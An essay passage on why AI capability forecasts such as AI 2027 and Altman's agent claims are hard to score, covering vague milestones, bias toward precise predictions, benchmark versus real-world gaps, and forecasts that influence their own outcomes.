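A prediction with a clear deadline is still hard to score if its milestone is vague. AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. *AI 2027* predicted that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate. They pointed to Claude Code, which was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Both verdicts are defensible because neither prediction specified how many agents there would be, whose work they would do, or how much of it.

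Scoring only precise predictions creates a different bias. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* warns that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard favours numbers over strategic claims that may matter more. A forecaster can predict chip purchases and revenue accurately and still be wrong about whether AI can take over research.

A forecast can also match benchmark results but not performance in practice. The 80% time horizon was slightly ahead of a central run of the *AI 2027* model, but Naam estimates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those AI completes reliably in real research work. A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings, or a delay of a little over two years if the horizon on real work also doubles every four months. Naam's figures imply that it doubles more slowly there, which would make the delay longer.

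Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. The US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing the race with China. A warning that reaches governments might lead them to slow development, and a forecast that would have been accurate would then look wrong. It might also persuade them to race, or investors to pay for more computers, which would help bring the date forward. Company leaders have even more influence over whether their own predictions come true. When Amodei explained his dates, he described Anthropic's plan to build models that are good at coding and AI research and use them to produce the next generation.

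The AI Futures forecasters assume that nobody slows development. This keeps their prediction separate from guesses about politics, but it could also make the forecast impossible to score. If governments or companies impose a long pause in 2027, the assumption will have failed, and nobody will learn whether an Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived on time. A short or partial pause would be even harder to handle, because graders would first have to agree on how many months it had delayed development.
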